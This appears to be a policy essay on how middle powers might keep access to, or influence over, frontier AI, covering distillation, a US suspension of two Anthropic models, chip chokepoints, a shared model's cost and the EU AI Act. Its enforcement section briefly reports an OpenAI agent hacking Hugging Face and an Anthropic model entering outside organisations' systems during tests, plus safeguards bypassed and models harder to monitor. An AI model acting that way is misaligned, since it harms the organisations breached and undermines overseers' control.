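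Nearly everyone who makes a strong claim about distillation has a stake in it. Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and Chinese developers would rather take credit for their own progress. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist who studies Chinese technology, argues in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books is an unreliable source on this subject. That is a fair criticism of Anthropic, but it has no bearing on how much distillation helps. There is strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models on a large scale, but only weak evidence that they would be far behind if they didn't.

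### Would a slower leader slow its followers?

*America First*, a post by mtslive, argues that the United States might slow the whole frontier without a treaty if Chinese progress depends on American models, though it labels this speculation. It adds that American companies could slow only the models they release and keep their lead by continuing privately. Rivals then couldn't see who was actually slowing down, and Fudenberg and Koh's agreement breaks down under that condition.

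Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, gives the idea a formula:

follower's speed = its own research + δ × the gap

Here δ is the share of the gap that spillovers from the leader close each month. As the follower approaches a leader that has stopped, it has less to copy and slows down. Gan uses the AI Futures Project's judgement that a follower six months behind would need about 12 months to catch such a leader. At constant speeds, this implies that spillovers supply about 80% of the follower's present progress. The share would be 94% if the lead were four months and 58% if it were eight. All three figures depend on the 12-month catch-up time, which nobody has measured.

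Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory does research 1.9 times as fast as its Chinese counterpart. This implies a much more independent follower, whose own research would run at 53% of the leader's speed instead of 20%. The table applies Gan's formula to both cases and to a follower that needs no help. Each follower starts six months behind and initially keeps pace with the leader.

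| | Own research at 20% of leader's speed | At 53% | At 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to catch a leader that stops | 12 months | 8 months | 6 months |
| Progress the follower loses in a year if the leader works at half speed | 3 months | 2 months | none |
| Time to overtake a leader working at half speed | never | about 3 years | 1 year |

The leader loses six months of progress in that year. So even a very dependent follower loses only half as much as the leader at first, and the lead shrinks in every case. In the first column, the follower eventually settles at the leader's new speed, and from then on slowing the leader slows everyone.

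The same disagreement also changes the estimate of how much research a leader has to keep doing. In Gan's full model, where AI also speeds up research, the leader puts half of its compute into research at full speed. It can cut that share to 0.86% and never lose the lead, because the follower's own research is only 13% as fast as the leader's. With Parrack's ratio, Gan's formula gives about 14% instead. If the lower figure is wrong, a government that relied on it would lose its lead.

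Some evidence suggests that followers depend on the leader less than Gan assumes. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) compares each developer's new models with its previous ones and with the best that rivals had. Developers improved most in the skills where they lagged, but this may be because weak models have more room for easy gains. After accounting for a developer's previous model, the study finds no evidence that stronger rivals lead to stronger new models. The data are observational, so the comparison could have missed a spillover.

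Chinese laboratories also invent methods of their own. DeepSeek developed one that reduces the memory a model needs while running, and a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO. The head of Arena, which runs a popular ranking of models, told The Information that Kimi K3 challenges the idea that Chinese developers advance simply by learning from American models. An American laboratory, Thinking Machines, has in turn used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in training its Inkling model, according to Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox*.

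Spillovers limit what followers can do, but followers also choose how hard to try, and a slower leader still leaves them every reason to do as much as they can. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), one laboratory's restraint does not slow the race at all, because each of the others still gains as much from speeding up. In that paper, three racing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human experts, and a common rule would stretch this to 69 months.

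The middle column is probably nearest the truth. Chinese laboratories do too much original work to fit the first column, and they have too little compute to be so close without help. If the middle column is right, then in the first year followers slow by about a third as much as the leader does. The leader could therefore pause for longer than its raw lead before followers catch up, but a pause lasting years would still need an agreement.

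### What business history adds

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) used data from American firms on 48 new products. On average, copying a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. *First-Mover Advantages* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 1988) reviewed evidence on leaders and followers in ordinary markets. A pioneer can learn faster, buy up scarce inputs and win customers who find it costly to switch. A later entrant can copy cheaply, wait to see what customers want, and profit when the technology changes or the pioneer becomes complacent.

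Early statistical studies favoured pioneers, but they mostly surveyed surviving businesses, whose managers decided for themselves whether to call their firm a pioneer. *Pioneer Advantage* (Golder and Tellis, 1993) instead used publications from the time to trace about 500 brands in 50 product categories. It found that 47% of pioneers had failed and that pioneers' average market share was 10%. The firms that led each market during its early growth had entered an average of 13 years after the pioneer. Only 8% of them failed, and their average share was 28%. Ampex, for example, sold the first commercial video recorders in 1956 for about $50,000 each, and Japanese firms worked for some twenty years on versions that households could afford.

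These numbers overstate how well followers do. Golder and Tellis defined early leaders by their success, so the 8% failure rate describes the late entrants that won and excludes the many that didn't. Markides and Geroski (2005), in *Fast Second*, advise large firms to let small ones open up a new market and to enter when a standard design is about to emerge, with enough money and distribution to take over.

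Copying is cheap in AI too, and customers can easily switch. Perplexity, an American search company, lets its subscribers choose a model from Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 cost 40% less than its American rivals at launch, as Axios reported. The rest of the advice fits a slower bloc badly. A fast second spends heavily at the right moment, which a bloc that holds back has promised not to do. It also waits for a standard design, but AI has not settled on one, and the best model changes every few weeks. Success in these studies means market share, which might give a cautious company revenue but no say over how others build the frontier.

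### Too little compute

Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together. Epoch AI doubts that inventing, copying and distilling can make up for a gap that size, because leaders can copy their followers too. Chinese chips won't close the gap soon. An analysis that Anthropic cites puts Huawei's production at 4% of Nvidia's total computing power in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

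The record since Epoch AI's April assessment is less clear. In December, the best Chinese open-weight model was only about three months behind. Chinese companies have found ways around the chip shortage. American prosecutors charged three people with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China, and Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their main models on American chips in Southeast Asia. Distillation is another way around the shortage, because the follower's training data is produced on the leader's chips.

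Compute matters even more during a pause. In Gan's model, a follower catches a halted leader in 12 months, or in 4.4 if it has as much compute as the leader. If both sides pause and their stocks of chips keep growing, the catch-up time falls from 12 months to 8.6 after a year of pausing and 5.7 after two. So owning plenty of chips can't guarantee that a bloc stays close, but it could let a deliberate follower catch up quickly if it decided to speed up.

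### Leaders that keep their best models private

A follower can't distil a model it can't query. Leaders could restrict their strongest models to internal use or selected customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview for two months in the spring. Lambert doubts this will become normal, because selling access to models is central to these companies' business. Anthropic reports that Chinese laboratories are also starting to keep their best models closed, which would make it harder for them to learn from one another.

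So far secrecy has delayed followers less than one might expect. Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026) describes K3 as a Mythos-level model that arrived months ahead of schedule, after Washington temporarily restricted exports of Mythos and Fable. But K3 was much worse than the leading models at hacking, the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview. Secrecy may have kept Moonshot from matching them, or Moonshot may have focused on other skills.

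Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation altogether would be a temporary setback and would hurt independent laboratories most, because large companies such as ByteDance and Xiaomi have plenty of their own data. Followers can also learn from open-weight models, which nobody can withdraw. Mowshowitz judged K3 to be further behind in pretraining than in the later stages of training. Distillation helps most in those later stages, so the effects of losing it would probably appear there first.

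### Recursive self-improvement

A constant lag matters more as progress speeds up. In Gan's scenario, an extreme case, the leader takes 15 months to cover the first half of the distance to AI that surpasses the best experts, and three months to cover the second half. A follower that stayed six months behind would be less than halfway when the leader finished. Leaders can also run more copies of better models on their own research, including unreleased ones. This combines the other two problems, because the developer with the most chips gains by keeping its best model private.

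In April, Epoch AI thought the gains from AI-run research were perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and expected that to change within a few years. Amodei thinks that change has since begun. The lag between public models has not clearly widened, but this is weak evidence against him because it leaves out internal models.

Followers can buy access to some of the leader's AI tools. MiniMax used Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, to write its own software, according to the NSA, CISA and the FBI. Ding argues that organisations also need time to adapt, and points to an OpenAI team that built a product without writing any code by hand and for a while spent every Friday cleaning up what the AI had produced. But that experiment involved three engineers, and a laboratory full of AI researchers can adapt much more easily than an economy. Access to the leader's current tools protects a follower more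 than this delay does, but the leader or its government can withdraw that access.

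## Keeping access: supply-chain bargaining and a shared model

A state that rents its AI can lose access overnight. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which the company had released three days earlier. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees, and the letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

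### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The government had learned that researchers at Amazon could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it find weaknesses in software. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could find the same weaknesses. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but the government did lift the order after 18 days. It let some American organisations return to Mythos 5 on 26 June, and the public got Fable 5 back on 1 July. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that, in exchange, Anthropic agreed to find and fix security risks itself, alert the government to malicious use and contribute to standards for later models. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to new models and a share of its compute for testing.

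The Commerce Department therefore took less than three weeks to change how a frontier developer works. Foreign governments and companies lost the same service, but every published commitment was to the American government or to other companies. Anton Leicht, who studies the politics of AI at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, thinks Washington hardly considered its allies, and in *The Moonshot* (2026) he describes their loss as "mere collateral damage" of a domestic policy.

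The immediate harm was small. Anthropic's other models stayed available, and the best of them, Claude Opus 4.8, was only 12 days older than Fable 5. But the order was clumsy and affected American customers as much as foreign ones, which probably helped to end it. If developers learn to verify nationality, a future order could preserve Americans' access and remove much of the domestic pressure to lift it.

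Buying from several companies would not have helped much. Leicht's *Import Imperatives* distinguishes three risks for countries that import AI: suppliers may raise prices, ration service when compute is short, or cut a country off. Having several suppliers protects against high prices, but gives little protection against a cut-off if they all answer to one government. In June, Washington also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners (Sobhan 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

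### Inputs that the leaders need

American developers depend on other countries too. *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how states exploit such dependence. Much of world trade and finance runs through a few hubs, and a state can use a hub as a *chokepoint* to cut others off. To do so, it needs legal authority over the hub and institutions that can use that authority, and the United States had both in Anthropic's case.

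The Netherlands has the strongest chokepoint outside the United States and China. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) notes that the Dutch company ASML has 100% of the market for extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Taiwan's TSMC is the largest contract chipmaker and manufactures for Nvidia, which designs most of the leading AI processors. South Korea leads in high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory these processors need, although the American company Micron also makes it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) adds optics, measuring instruments, wafers and chip materials from Europe, Japan and South Korea.

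Refusing to sell any of these would take effect far more slowly than the June order. Chipmakers could keep using the EUV machines they already own, so withholding new ones would probably reduce the supply of AI processors only after a year or more. Withholding memory would reduce it sooner, once stocks ran out. Even then, developers would keep the processors they already had.

Suppose a leader's stock of chips would normally double in a year, and a refusal halves the number it can add. After six months it has 1.21 times its original stock instead of 1.41, or 15% less, and its research is 8% slower by Parrack's square-root rule. After a year it has 25% fewer chips and its research is 13% slower. If it could add no chips at all, its research would be 29% slower after a year. The leader could protect its research by taking chips away from customers, most obviously foreign ones.

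Refusing to supply would also hurt the suppliers. ASML sells its EUV machines to chipmakers in Taiwan, South Korea and the United States, so a Dutch refusal would harm two likely partners before it affected any AI developer. If South Korea refused, its memory makers would lose their best customers, and data centres in Europe and Japan would also run short of processors.

Energy and manufacturing are different because a country gains more by offering them than by threatening to withhold them. In a financial model from the Carnegie Endowment (2026), how soon a data centre can start work matters more than the price of electricity. A one-year delay costs a 100-megawatt American site more than $500 million over its life. At the same rate, a country that could connect a one-gigawatt site a year earlier would save its owner about $5 billion. Forethought's essay *How can the middle powers avoid getting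 trounced* recommends hosting secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. That would help against rationing, but not against an order like the one in June, which barred foreigners from the models wherever they were.

Leicht expects AI to multiply the output of whatever factories and armies a country already has, so an American lead in AI would be worth more if its allies had more industry to apply it to. According to Brookings, China accounted for 54% of the industrial robots installed worldwide in 2024 and has about 4.5 times as many in use as Japan, so the United States has reason to want its allies' help. Leicht advises countries to make the bargain early because the terms will get worse as AI grows more important. The economist Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, replies that tying Europe's industry to American laboratories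 would lead to further capture.

### Why Washington may not believe the threat

The blogger guywj argues in *The Future's Not Set* that ASML, a chokepoint in the chip supply chain, gave Europe almost no leverage in the negotiations over export controls and even attracted more American pressure. The United States could respond in security, finance and trade, where Europe depends on it heavily. American rules also cover some chipmaking equipment that foreign firms build with American technology, so the Dutch government does not have sole authority over this chokepoint.

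A threat is credible only if the side making it would still want to carry it out after the other side refused. For a coalition that withholds an input to win access, the condition is roughly:

chance that Washington gives in × value of access > lost sales + cost of retaliation

If access is worth 10 and the coalition would lose 2 in sales and 5 from retaliation, it should go ahead only if it thinks the chance of success is above 70%. If it would lose 8 from retaliation, it gains nothing even if success is certain. Washington can also aim its retaliation at one member. If five countries share the gain equally, each gets 2, so a country that bears all the retaliation does better by leaving. Washington could also draw a member away by promising it data centres and an exemption from export controls.

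American officials already seem wary of such coalitions. Pax Silica is an American-led group for securing AI supply chains, and its 24 signatories include Japan, South Korea and the European Union. According to Brookings, Reuters reported in August on a draft State Department letter saying that membership could not be combined with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The letter was aimed at a Chinese organisation, but its wording could also cover an independent club of allies. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

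guywj proposes that countries pool their chokepoints, such as Dutch lithography, Korean memory, and Canadian and Norwegian energy, so that each can better withstand retaliation. Nobody has seriously tried this, and a failed attempt would do little harm. Leicht would ask for much less, which makes success more likely. His coalition would threaten to withhold inputs only if Washington stopped it from buying chips. Nvidia would then have a reason to lobby on the coalition's side, because it would lose both a customer and its own supplies. *How can the middle powers avoid getting trounced* argues that countries need a real alternative to the United States, and that China is the only one. Brookings thinks countries should not use their inputs to apply pressure at all, because that would invite the confrontation they want to avoid.

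Most of these plans aim at access to AI rather than influence over how leading developers build it. A supply contract gives developers more revenue and no reason to slow down. The Forethought essay goes further, proposing that if the United States were heading for total dominance, other countries should demand first a slower pace and then a superintelligence designed to refuse to crush them. The essay acknowledges that Washington may reject a pause and that nobody could easily verify such a design. A coalition would need much more leverage for these demands than for a supply contract, and it might have to give up secure access to make them.

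### The price of a shared frontier model

If bargaining fails, a group of countries could build its own model. Leicht estimates that a frontier model would cost about $500 billion over four years. He stresses that his figures could be far off and claims only to have the order of magnitude right.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| About 3 million AI chips, in secure data centres | $275–300 billion |
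| Payments to win over voters, industries and host regions | $80 billion |
| Staff | $65 billion |
| Rented compute until the data centres are ready | $25 billion |
| Buying up existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Use of foreign AI coding agents | $3 billion |
| Total | $486–511 billion |

The chips would need 5 to 6 gigawatts of power, and there would be roughly as many of them as one large American laboratory plans to install. The staff budget includes $40 billion for about 3,000 technical staff, or $3.3 million a year each. Leicht justifies this pay by noting that the project, unlike American laboratories, could not offer shares that might soar in value. He also thinks hiring former employees of those laboratories would be the quickest way to learn their methods.

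Leicht's price for compute looks high. The European Commission expects a data centre with at least 100,000 advanced chips to cost at least €4–5 billion, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). That is about $46,000 to $57,000 per chip, compared with Leicht's $92,000 to $100,000. At the Commission's price, his total would fall to about $350–380 billion. But in a June interview with Reed (2026), he guessed that every six months of waiting would add about $100 billion to the total.

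Governments would have to pay most of the project's cost. Leicht thinks the EU, Canada and Australia are the most likely founders and doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) is more optimistic and argues that Britain should help lead such cooperation. At $125 billion a year, the project would cost about 5.5% of the roughly €2 trillion that EU public authorities spend annually on goods, services and construction. Governments could afford this, but Leicht told Reed that probably no treasury would agree to it, because the project has no clear market and Washington could sabotage it.

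For that money, he expects a first model a few months behind the frontier soon after the data centres open, and a frontier model perhaps two years after the launch. That second model would stay at the frontier for about three months unless the coalition kept paying. Governments might have to push their own industries to use it.

For a coalition that aims for caution, a more basic reason to hesitate is that Leicht's project would add another developer racing at full speed, and the plan does not promise to go slower than the Americans. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, adding a team close to the leader leaves every team with less room for safety precautions.

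### A cheaper model that stays behind

Leicht rejects the compromise of a shared model that deliberately stays some months behind the frontier. If Washington restricts access to the best models, a follower can no longer see or distil them and will fall further behind. If it doesn't, countries can buy the best models instead of paying to build their own.

The June 2026 interruption fell between these cases. The newest model was unavailable for 18 days while older ones remained on sale, and a follower would have been useful if the order had covered those too. Leicht himself suggested in *Import Imperatives* that European allies could keep a developer such as France's Mistral as a joint fallback. Such a fallback wouldn't need to match the frontier, but it would have to cost much less than $500 billion.

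Parrack estimates that a leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart. If 3 million chips match an American laboratory, about 860,000 would match a Chinese one, costing roughly $40 billion at the Commission's price or up to $85 billion at Leicht's. That would pay for a developer that follows the frontier as fast as it can and learns from American models, as Moonshot does. A slower developer would cost less but fall steadily further behind.

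Europe's plans are closer to this scale than to Leicht's. In July the Commission invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 chips each, or at least 700,000 if all seven are built. *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026) reports that it offered €10 billion in public money and hoped for €20 billion more from investors. But consortia will run the sites as businesses, and no single project would get all the chips. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) puts the money actually committed at about €1 billion. The first sites should open around mid-2028 and will use American chips.

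The other projects are much smaller. European governments and companies have agreed to set up a European Future AI Lab for frontier research, starting in the second quarter of 2027 with just over €1 billion, according to Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab*. Japan's Noetra, which builds models for robots and factories, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, less than 1% of Leicht's number. South Korea has achieved more with limited money. Its Ministry of Science counts eight notable Korean models in 2025, against 59 American and 35 Chinese, though none of the eight matches the best of the others.

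A shared follower model would also compete with free Chinese open-weight models, which Brookings thinks weakens the commercial case for another general-purpose model. The case would be stronger if Chinese developers stopped publishing their best work or if governments refused to run Chinese models in sensitive systems. The coalition would face American opposition if it published its own model. Leicht told 80,000 Hours that Washington would worry about terrorists using an open model only four months behind the frontier, and that American companies would have only four months to sell each new model before a free one undercut it.

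### Advice to countries that will not build

In February, four months before the cut-off, Leicht advised against building frontier AI at all. *The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that countries that cannot win the race to build frontier AI should compete to use it well. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's summary, this means securing durable access, reforming the public sector, occupying a valuable bottleneck, and supporting citizens when income moves from labour to capital. The advice suits a government whose hospitals and ministries barely use the models they can already buy, but it depends on access, which the June cut-off showed to be fragile. Ball has advised the White House on AI, so he knows the American side's interests well. Leicht still prefers deals with the United States and treats the $500 billion project as the answer only if those deals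 fail and the frontier proves as decisive as he fears.

Chatham House describes four strategies and the costs of each:

- *Specialise*, as the Netherlands does in lithography. This requires guessing years ahead which inputs will matter, and keeping control of them. Chatham House regards Google's purchase of the British laboratory DeepMind in 2014 as a serious strategic loss for Britain.
- *Align* with the United States or China. The United Arab Emirates traded money and energy for access to American models and a large data centre. A country that aligns is exposed if its patron's priorities change.
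- *Share* resources with other countries, as EU members do with supercomputers. A group is harder to isolate, but its members have to trust one another.
- *Hedge* by combining suppliers, as Japan does. This takes a lot of technical skill and may make every supplier suspicious.

Specialising and sharing give a country some bargaining power over the leaders. Aligning mostly removes that power, and hedging makes a country harder to coerce but gives it little influence over others.

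Brookings recommends pooling the work that needs scale, such as large training runs, compute and testing, while each country keeps control of its own applications. It calls this "modular sovereignty" and would concentrate on AI for power grids, hospitals, railways and defence, where buyers care who controls a system as well as how capable it is. Governments would promise to buy from the shared projects, giving them revenue to borrow against. Airbus succeeded with binding orders and one company responsible for delivery, while Gaia-X, a European cloud project, had neither and never produced a rival to the American providers. Brookings presents its goal as modest but expects it to require several hundred billion dollars, far more than the tens of billions that European and national programmes can plausibly supply.

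### How much lag each use can stand

Whether a follower's model is good enough depends on what its users have to keep up with. Lag matters most in AI research, because each model helps to build the next. Leicht expects a new laboratory without American coding agents to work much more slowly, and notes that Anthropic already restricts using its strongest models to develop rival ones.

In cyber defence, the standard is set by the attackers' best model. Defenders who find a flaw first need time to fix it before attackers can find it too:

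spare time = attackers' lag − defenders' lag − time to fix

Criminals can use open-weight models, which were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in AISI's hacking tests. If attackers are 6 months behind and a fix takes 2 months to reach users, defenders with a frontier model have 4 months to spare, but those using a shared model 4 months behind the frontier have no time to spare. Against a hostile state with a frontier model, even defenders with an equally advanced model have no time to spare. Access to the newest models therefore matters more in cyber defence than almost anywhere else. In June, the first users to regain access to Mythos 5 were American.

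Businesses in close competition have a similar problem. Leicht's extreme case is financial trading, where firms already pay heavily for tiny speed advantages. He also warns that governments may struggle to process large numbers of AI-written applications, lawsuits and regulatory filings if their own systems are weaker than the public's.

Industrial research can usually wait longer. Leicht told Reed that a few months' delay in discovering a material matters little if production takes 24 months. A four-month lag is a sixth of that time, but it would be two-thirds if automated factories cut production to six months. The leader could then also use each product's results to improve the next one sooner. Patents are an exception even now, because a rival that files first may be able to block the follower altogether.

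Health care and administration have no such opponent. A system that writes medical notes or answers questions about pensions has to be accurate and reliable, and if an older model already meets that standard, a newer one adds little. A hospital that takes a year to approve a system will be using a model at least a year old, whoever built it, so faster approval could help it more than access to the frontier. A shared model six months behind the frontier would be good enough for most of these uses, but the same country's cyber-defence agency would still need the newest American models.

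## Selling into a cautious market

Developers need customers, so a bloc that builds no frontier model can still set conditions for selling on its territory. Those conditions sometimes spread abroad because firms find it cheaper to follow one large market's rules everywhere, which is known as the *Brussels effect*. The law professor Anu Bradford (2012) named it in *The Brussels Effect* and argued that only the EU had this power across many areas of law, from privacy to the environment. Reviewing Bradford's later book, Patrin (2021), in *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect*, recalled travelling regularly to Japan as a consultant to brief manufacturers on new EU laws.

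Bradford sets five conditions:

- The market is so large that firms lose more by leaving it than by obeying its rules.
- The government has the staff and expertise to write good rules and enforce them.
- It wants stricter rules than other governments do. Otherwise firms already comply and nothing changes.
- The rules apply to something that can't easily move away. Consumers stay where they are, but investors can take their money to a country with looser rules.
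- Firms gain more from having one standard than from making different products for different markets. Bradford calls such products or conduct *non-divisible*.

The first four conditions give a government power over what firms do in its own market, and the last one carries its rules abroad.

### Leave, split or comply everywhere

A firm that faces a new rule in one bloc can leave that market, make a separate version for it, or sell one compliant version everywhere. Let *M* be the profit the firm would earn worldwide without the rule, and *s* the bloc's share of it. Meeting the rule has a one-off cost, *K*. A compliant product also loses a fraction *q* of its profit wherever the firm sells it, because it is more limited or costs more to run. A second version costs an extra *F* to build and maintain. The payoffs are:

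leave: (1 − *s*) × *M*

separate version: *M* − *s* × *q* × *M* − *K* − *F*

one version everywhere: *M* − *q* × *M* − *K*

The numbers in this example are invented. *M* is 100, *K* is 5, *F* is 8 and *q* is 10%.

| Bloc's share of profit | Leave | Separate version | One version everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | **90** | 86 | 85 |
| 16% | 84 | **85.4** | 85 |
| 30% | 70 | 84 | **85** |

The firm leaves the bloc's market if the bloc's share is below about 14%, makes a separate version for the bloc if the share is between 14% and 20%, and complies everywhere if it is above 20%. Selling one compliant version everywhere is worth 85 whatever the bloc's share. A bigger share makes leaving more expensive and a separate version less useful, because a separate version only saves money on sales outside the bloc.

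The cost of making a second version matters at least as much as market size. If *F* falls from 8 to 1, the firm stays in any market that provides more than about 7% of its profit, but the bloc would have to provide 90% before the firm changed its product elsewhere. A cheap second version therefore makes the firm more likely to comply within the bloc but very unlikely to change what it sells abroad.

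AI rules differ widely in this respect. A company can switch off a feature for European users at little cost, so a rule about features will probably affect only Europe. Following a rule about training data only in Europe could require a second model, which is very expensive. A risk assessment, once done, is valid everywhere and doesn't make the product worse, so *q* is zero and a separate version saves nothing. The firm then only has to decide whether to sell in the bloc, and in the example it does so if the bloc provides more than 5% of its profit.

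### What researchers expected from the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk of their use, with separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and coding agents. Two years before the EU adopted the Act, *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) predicted that firms would sell some EU-compliant products abroad (a *de facto* effect) and that other governments would copy some of the rules (a *de jure* effect).

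They expected the rules for "high-risk" systems, which they put at 5% to 15% of the EU's AI market, to have the strongest effect on firms. They thought this effect was likely for medical devices, some software for managing workers and certain legal tools, but less likely for credit scoring, because its markets are more regional. They stressed the cost of "early forking", in which a developer changes a basic feature early on and then has to maintain two sets of technology. They also thought the effect might extend to general-purpose models, although the draft law did not yet classify them as high-risk.

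Nobody can yet check the main prediction, because the EU has postponed the high-risk rules. An amending law delays the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside products that the EU already regulates by 12 months, to 2 August 2028, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business news service Yicai. The law also added bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, on systems that generate child abuse material or explicit images of people without their consent.

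### Who signed the code of practice

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models did take effect on time, in August 2025. Developers have to document their models and respect copyright, and those with the most powerful models also have to assess and reduce serious risks. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, written by independent experts, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reported that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, and that the US administration accused the European Commission of forcing American companies to sign.

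Kroet (2025) counted 26 companies among the first to sign the code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

In April 2026 the European Commission listed 28 full signatories, and by September its *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21. The firms that dropped off were small ones, not frontier developers. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba were on neither list, so the code covers most of the leaders but none of their closest Chinese followers. These four companies must still obey the EU AI Act if they sell in Europe.

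The signatures are weaker evidence for a Brussels effect than they look, because the companies might have followed many of the same practices without the code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all published safety frameworks before it existed, and much of the safety chapter repeats commitments from those frameworks. The main change is that a company can now be fined for dropping a practice that used to be voluntary.

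### Products that came late or not at all

Some companies have partly withdrawn from Europe by releasing products there later or not at all. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* examines 375 language-model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11% of releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. In 56 of these 68 cases, GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause, usually data protection law and especially its limits on training with personal data. It found no strong evidence that the AI Act caused any of them, but the Act's rules for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data and were not yet enforceable.

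The longest wait for a model that led the field was 71 days, for the web version of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, though developers could use the model through its programming interface on the same day as Americans. If a model earns money for about six months before a better one replaces it, a 71-day delay costs its maker 39% of what it would have earned in that market, a substantial loss if the company could have complied sooner.

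Meta delayed or withheld about 26% of its releases in the EU, more than any other company. It gave away the weights of many of its models and earned little from them directly, so it had less to lose by staying out. Delays became rarer, and there were none in the first five months of 2026. GovAI suggests this happened because the companies had become more commercial and regulators had clarified the rules. Both explanations fit the formulas, because a larger *M* makes leaving more expensive and a clearer rule lowers *K*.

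Other European laws still keep products out. Apple postponed its new AI version of Siri on iPhones and iPads in the EU because of the Digital Markets Act, a competition law for large platforms. Apple said that regulators had rejected all its proposals (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*), while officials blamed Apple (ABC News, 2026, *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout*). According to CEPA, an American think tank, many European policymakers suspected that companies were delaying launches on purpose to discredit the rules. A company that bargains this way may leave for a while even when staying is the better choice under the formulas, hoping for a lower *K* later. In *AI at Risk in the EU*, Arnal (2025) instead blames national authorities' often contradictory interpretations of data protection law.

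GovAI suggests that American national security concerns, such as those behind the June order on Fable 5, may now limit European access to the frontier more than regulation does.

### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their developers. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) puts the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company that makes more than 3% of its sales in the EU would lose more revenue each year by leaving than it would pay in one maximum fine. But a company whose compliance costs exceeded the fine might prefer to pay it, so the power to take a model off the market is the stronger threat.

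The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. They covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, Euractiv reported in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. It then questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's accidents, in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face and an Anthropic model got into the systems of three outside organisations during tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their safety practices since. It was also looking into reports that new frontier models are harder to monitor. By 6 December it was preparing formal investigations that could open that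 month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The Commission confirmed only that it was assessing the replies.

Within four months, regulators from a bloc with no frontier developer of its own had made two leading American AI companies answer questions about their internal security. No public record yet shows that either company changed a practice because of those questions.

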